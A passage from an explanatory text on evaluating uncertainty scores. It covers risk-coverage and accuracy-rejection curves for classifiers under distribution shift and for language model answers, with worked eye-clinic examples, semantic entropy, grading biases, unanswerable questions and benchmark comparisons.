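*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) therefore proposes a single risk-coverage curve over ordinary inputs, inputs from unknown classes, and inputs from known classes under changed conditions. Every prediction is scored as correct or incorrect. Predictions on unknown classes are always incorrect, while those on known classes depend on the classifier.

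Suppose 800 patients come from the old hospital, where the classifier is 90% accurate, and 200 come from a new one, where it is 80% accurate. Accuracy on all 1,000 is 88%, and the clinic can refer 200 patients. A perfect detector of new-hospital photographs would refer all 200 new patients, including 160 the classifier had diagnosed correctly, and accuracy on the remaining 800 would be 90%. If a score instead referred 200 patients who included 70 of the 120 errors, accuracy on the remaining 800 would be 93.8%, whichever hospital the patients came from. A test that labelled every new-hospital photograph as foreign would treat the 160 correct diagnoses there as failures.

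*Know When to Abstain* (2025) points out that methods combining selective classification with OOD detection, which were designed for unknown classes, usually need adapting when the classes stay the same. It replaces the distributions of familiar and foreign inputs with those of correctly and wrongly classified ones. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best score is then the ratio of these two densities, and nobody has to decide which inputs count as foreign.

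Each new condition should still have its own curve, because a pooled curve can rise while accuracy falls at the new hospital. The best score can differ between hospitals, as it did for the tissue slides in FD-Shifts. A threshold set at the old hospital may also lead to many more or many fewer referrals at the new one, so the clinic needs some labelled cases from the new hospital before it can rely on the rejection rate or the accuracy.

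### What to report

A paper or supplier that recommends an uncertainty score for use on mixed inputs should report:

1. **The accuracy-rejection curve on familiar data**, with the accuracy before rejection and the MSP's curve for the same classifier.
2. **The OOD AUROC for each foreign dataset**, with near-OOD and far-OOD results kept apart.
3. **The mixed curve at stated proportions**, including one close to what users expect. If a kept foreign input costs more than a familiar error, the report should give the cost as well.
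4. **A separate curve for each changed condition**, such as a new hospital or camera, with correctness as the label.
5. **How the authors chose every weight and threshold**, and on which data. Results with thresholds tuned on the test set belong in a separate column.
6. **The values of $\phi$, $\rho$ and $A$ at a range of thresholds**, so that a clinic with a different share of foreign patients can work out its own mixed curve.

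## Rejection curves for language model answers

Suppose the eye clinic also wants a language model to answer patients' written questions, with a nurse taking over the doubtful ones. As before, the clinic gives every answer an uncertainty score, rejects the most uncertain answers first, and measures the accuracy of the rest. But it needs different scores, because the model writes free text instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. It also needs a way to judge which answers are correct, and the method it chooses can change which score performs best.

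### Scores for a whole answer

A language model writes one token at a time, each a word or part of a word, and gives every token a probability. The simplest score is the likelihood of the answer, which is the product of these probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer has a likelihood of 0.81 and a ten-token answer has a likelihood of 0.35, so longer answers tend to look more uncertain. Perplexity averages the logarithms of the token probabilities instead, so it gives both answers the same score.

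Agreement scores are based on how similar a model's answers are when it answers the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. One of them, Deg, is one minus the average similarity over all pairs of answers.

The clinic can also prompt the model to output its confidence as a percentage or to evaluate whether a proposed answer is true. In the second case, the score is the probability that the model assigns to the token "True", called P(True).

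Semantic entropy measures how widely the sampled answers are spread over different meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute it as follows:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model can judge.
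3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and divide by the total for all groups.
4. Compute the entropy of the resulting shares.

Suppose a patient asks which part of the eye a cataract clouds, and the clinic samples five answers.

| Sampled answer | Probability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The lens | 0.30 | Lens |
| It clouds the lens | 0.10 | Lens |
| The lens of the eye | 0.05 | Lens |
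| The cornea | 0.04 | Cornea |
| It clouds the cornea | 0.01 | Cornea |

The lens group has 0.45 of the total of 0.50, a share of 0.9, and the cornea group has 0.1. The semantic entropy is

$$-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 = 0.33$$

If the model's provider doesn't reveal probabilities, the clinic can count answers instead. The shares are then 3/5 and 2/5, which gives a "discrete" semantic entropy of 0.67. Counting every wording as a separate answer would give 1.61. If all five answers named the lens in different words, semantic entropy would be zero, but the entropy over wordings would still be 1.61.

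The score would also be zero if all five answers named the cornea. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with the random seed, and say that it doesn't address mistakes a model makes consistently. The method can also group answers incorrectly. In one of their examples, some sampled answers gave the year a television service was launched and others gave the exact date. The method treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer.

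### The results that popularised the area

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, using five question sets that covered trivia, general knowledge, biology, web searches and arithmetic. They sampled ten answers per question to compute the score, and graded a separate answer generated with very little randomness. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, the failure AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning.

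They also reported the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which they called AURAC and presented as a new measure. Nadeem and colleagues had proposed the curve itself in 2009. Later studies of language models have often reported this area, under either name, alongside failure AUROC.

In a further test, GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people. The researchers checked 150 claims from these biographies, and 45 were false. Discrete semantic entropy gave the best accuracy until about 20% of the claims were rejected, after which a version of P(True) did slightly better.

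### Deciding which answers are right

Many studies grade answers by their word overlap with a reference answer. A common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. Dividing its length by the number of words in the answer gives precision, and dividing it by the number in the reference gives recall. F1 combines the two. If the reference is "the lens", the results can be quite wrong:

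| Answer | Words in common | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cataract clouds the lens of the eye | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.40 |
| The cornea | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If answers pass at 0.5 or above, the correct answer fails and the wrong one passes. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) sets the threshold at 0.3, where both would pass.

Grading errors distort an evaluation most when they depend on something that also affects the uncertainty score, such as answer length. Suppose a model gives 100 short and 100 long answers, and 70 of each are correct. Length is then unrelated to correctness, so a score that rates long answers as more uncertain has a failure AUROC of 0.5. If the grader wrongly fails 40 of the correct long answers, the measured AUROC rises to 0.70. If those 40 errors are instead split evenly between short and long answers, it stays at 0.5.

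Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that grading errors related to the uncertainty score bias failure AUROC, while unrelated errors only add noise and pull results towards 0.5. They also compare eight uncertainty scores under seven grading methods, using four models and four datasets. Answer length alone did about as well as scores designed to measure uncertainty when the grader used word overlap or a similar automatic text comparison, but it ranked last when the graders were language models.

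Perplexity can still be biased by answer length, but in the opposite direction from likelihood. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) reports that for Llama 3.1 8B, average perplexity fell as answers got longer.

Santilli and colleagues also had people grade 450 answers, with four people per answer. Language models agreed best with the human grades, so the researchers recommend using a model as the grader after checking it against human judgements. They warn against using the same model to grade answers and compute the uncertainty score, because the two may share mistakes. A clinic can check for length bias by including answer length among the scores it compares. If length does well, the clinic should check the grading before trusting the ranking.

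### Unanswerable questions in place of foreign inputs

A language model's training data are so broad that there is no clear line between familiar and unfamiliar questions, so researchers use substitutes for OOD tests. One substitute is to test on a new subject area, which matters most for scores that have to be trained. For example, Farquhar and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict errors from a model's internal features, and it did worse when the test questions came from a different dataset.

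Another substitute is a question with no answer. *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025), for example, includes a dataset of questions about things that don't exist. A classifier can never be right about a disease outside its list, but a language model can respond correctly to such a question by saying that it has no answer. Responses to unanswerable questions can therefore be marked correct or incorrect, and one accuracy-rejection curve can cover both answerable and unanswerable questions.

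The labels need careful checking, though. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) describes a score built only to recognise unanswerable questions, and reports wrong labels in 26% of the cases examined. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) also tests whether scores separate "answerable" from "non-answerable" questions, but it connects this to whether the model is likely to know the answer, which is closer to a test for ordinary errors.

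*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 uncertainty scores on 539 sets of three related questions. The first question in each set has one correct answer, the second accepts any of several answers, and the third lacks a detail the model needs. For the third, only a request for clarification counted as correct, and the models almost never made one. The table shows the prediction rejection ratio, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, averaged over five models.

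| Score | One correct answer | Several correct answers | One correct answer, mixed with ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Likelihood | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Deg | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 |

Semantic density, which combines probabilities with similarity of meaning, ranked first of 16 scores on ordinary errors but tied for eighth when the test also included ambiguous questions. The models tended to pick one interpretation of an ambiguous question and stick to it, so their answers to these questions looked more certain than ordinary wrong answers.

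Questions with several correct answers cause the opposite problem. If a patient asks for an example of an eye disease and the model is equally likely to name any of four diseases, the semantic entropy is $\ln 4$, or 1.39, even though all four answers are correct. A clinic that used this score would send such questions to the nurse before the one about cataracts.

Kuan, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Walking Through Uncertainty*, found that two scores can even swap places. They tested models that answer questions about sound recordings. On four benchmarks of general understanding and reasoning, semantic entropy beat an entropy based on answer likelihood with all three models. The order was less stable on AQUA-Bench, which includes questions that the recording can't answer. These are failure AUROCs for P(True) and for an entropy averaged per token:

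| Model | Reasoning (SAKURA), P(True) | Reasoning, entropy per token | AQUA-Bench, P(True) | AQUA-Bench, entropy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

With the smallest model, P(True) was clearly better on reasoning questions and close to useless on AQUA-Bench, while entropy per token showed the opposite pattern. The other two models showed no such reversal. The AQUA-Bench numbers measure how well a score separates right from wrong responses, so they don't directly show how well it detects unanswerable questions.

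### Comparisons on ordinary questions

No family of scores does best on every dataset. In *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025) drew accuracy-rejection curves for Llama 3.1 8B on five datasets. Discrete semantic entropy and agreement scores based on meaning did best on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. On SimpleQA, a much harder set of factual questions, rejecting answers by these scores did not raise accuracy, and stated confidence and P(True) had the best failure AUROCs. The same model answered the questions and graded the answers, which may have favoured the scores that rely on the model's own judgement.

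Studies have found conflicting results on mathematics. Xia and colleagues found that the 20% of answers with the lowest semantic entropy were all correct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* reports that all the uncertainty scores it tested performed poorly on the same dataset, and suggests that models often follow wrong reasoning confidently. Grading by word overlap may also have contributed to the poor results, because a wrong solution can share most of its words with the correct one. *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers* (2025) likewise found that entropy detects errors much better on questions that need little or no reasoning.

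A broad benchmark from June 2026 covers 21 methods and five models. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, conclude that Deg and EigV, a similar agreement score, are the best overall. That ranking averages seven measures, including several of calibration, and it hides large differences between models. These are failure AUROCs on TriviaQA:

| Score | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-1B |
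|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.676 | 0.847 | 0.618 |
| Perplexity | 0.710 | 0.821 | 0.628 |
| Deg | 0.699 | 0.757 | 0.814 |

Deg was far better than likelihood for the Llama model but clearly worse for the larger Qwen model. When that Qwen model wrote programs, Deg's failure AUROC was 0.483, about chance. A clinic would therefore have to test the scores on the model it plans to use, with questions from its own patients.

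### Areas from different models

The audio study shows how misleading it can be to compare areas between models. These are its results for P(True) on AQUA-Bench, with the normalised values worked out from the published accuracies and areas:

| Model | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | Area under the curve | Perfect area | Prediction rejection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
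| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.19 |

The Qwen model has twice the area, but its score hardly separates right from wrong responses. Rejecting its responses at random would already give an area of 0.76. No score could have given Audio Flamingo 3 an area above 0.49, because 82% of its responses were wrong.

The same problem can occur within a single model's results. In Ou and colleagues' table for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, a score that counts distinct meanings has a failure AUROC of 0.52 and an area of 0.044. The score ranks answers almost at random, so its area is close to the accuracy of those answers, which must be around 4%. At 4.4% accuracy, even a perfect uncertainty score would have an area of only 0.18, but P(True) has an area of 0.38 in the same table. P(True) must have been tested on a more accurate set of answers, perhaps because the researchers used a different prompt,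 so the areas don't compare scores on the same answers.

The prediction rejection ratio corrects for accuracy, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) describes it as a standard measure for this kind of test. But Goloburda and colleagues compute it only up to a rejection rate of 75%, and *ReDAct* (2026) stops at 50%, so their values aren't comparable unless someone recomputes them over the same range.

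### Several models in one system

*CUSP* extends semantic entropy to groups of models that answer questions about images. Each model gives ten answers. The method groups all the answers by meaning, averages across models the share of answers with each meaning, and computes the entropy of those averages. As with the ensembles of classifiers described earlier, this entropy splits into the models' average uncertainty and their disagreement.

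The researchers tested groups of three models on science and university-level questions. With small models, the pooled entropy had a failure AUROC of 0.764 and an area under the accuracy-rejection curve of 0.889. With commercial models, which included Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.6 Terra, disagreement did best, with a failure AUROC of 0.819 and an area of 0.910.

Accuracy affects these areas too. With the commercial models, pooled entropy had a failure AUROC 0.005 lower than the entropy of a simple majority vote, but its area was 0.036 larger. The pooled answers were also more accurate than the majority's (79.7% against 74.0% over groups of all sizes), which probably explains much of the larger area.

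In a separate test, a coordinating model questioned three small vision models over three rounds before answering, and it got 63 of 100 questions right. The best uncertainty score was the highest pooled entropy of the three rounds, with a failure AUROC of 0.619 and an area under the accuracy-rejection curve of 0.699. That area would average 0.63 with random rejection and reach 0.92 with a perfect score, so the prediction rejection ratio is about 0.24. With only 37 errors, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.06. The score was probably better than chance, but its lead of 0.013 over the entropy of the models' votes is too small to be meaningful.

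### What to do with a rejected answer

A system can also respond to uncertainty by using more computation. Kuan and colleagues let their models answer questions about recordings directly when uncertainty was low, and otherwise had them describe the recording and reason step by step. On the MMAU benchmark, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B from 71% to 76% and used 41% as many tokens as reasoning about every question. On MMAR, direct answers were 59% accurate, reasoning about every question lowered accuracy to 54%, and the selective system reached 58%.

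That experiment used a threshold of 0.25, chosen after preliminary trials. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) points out that an uncertainty score doesn't supply a threshold or guarantee any error rate among the accepted answers. As with the photographs, the clinic would have to set the threshold using its own graded sample.
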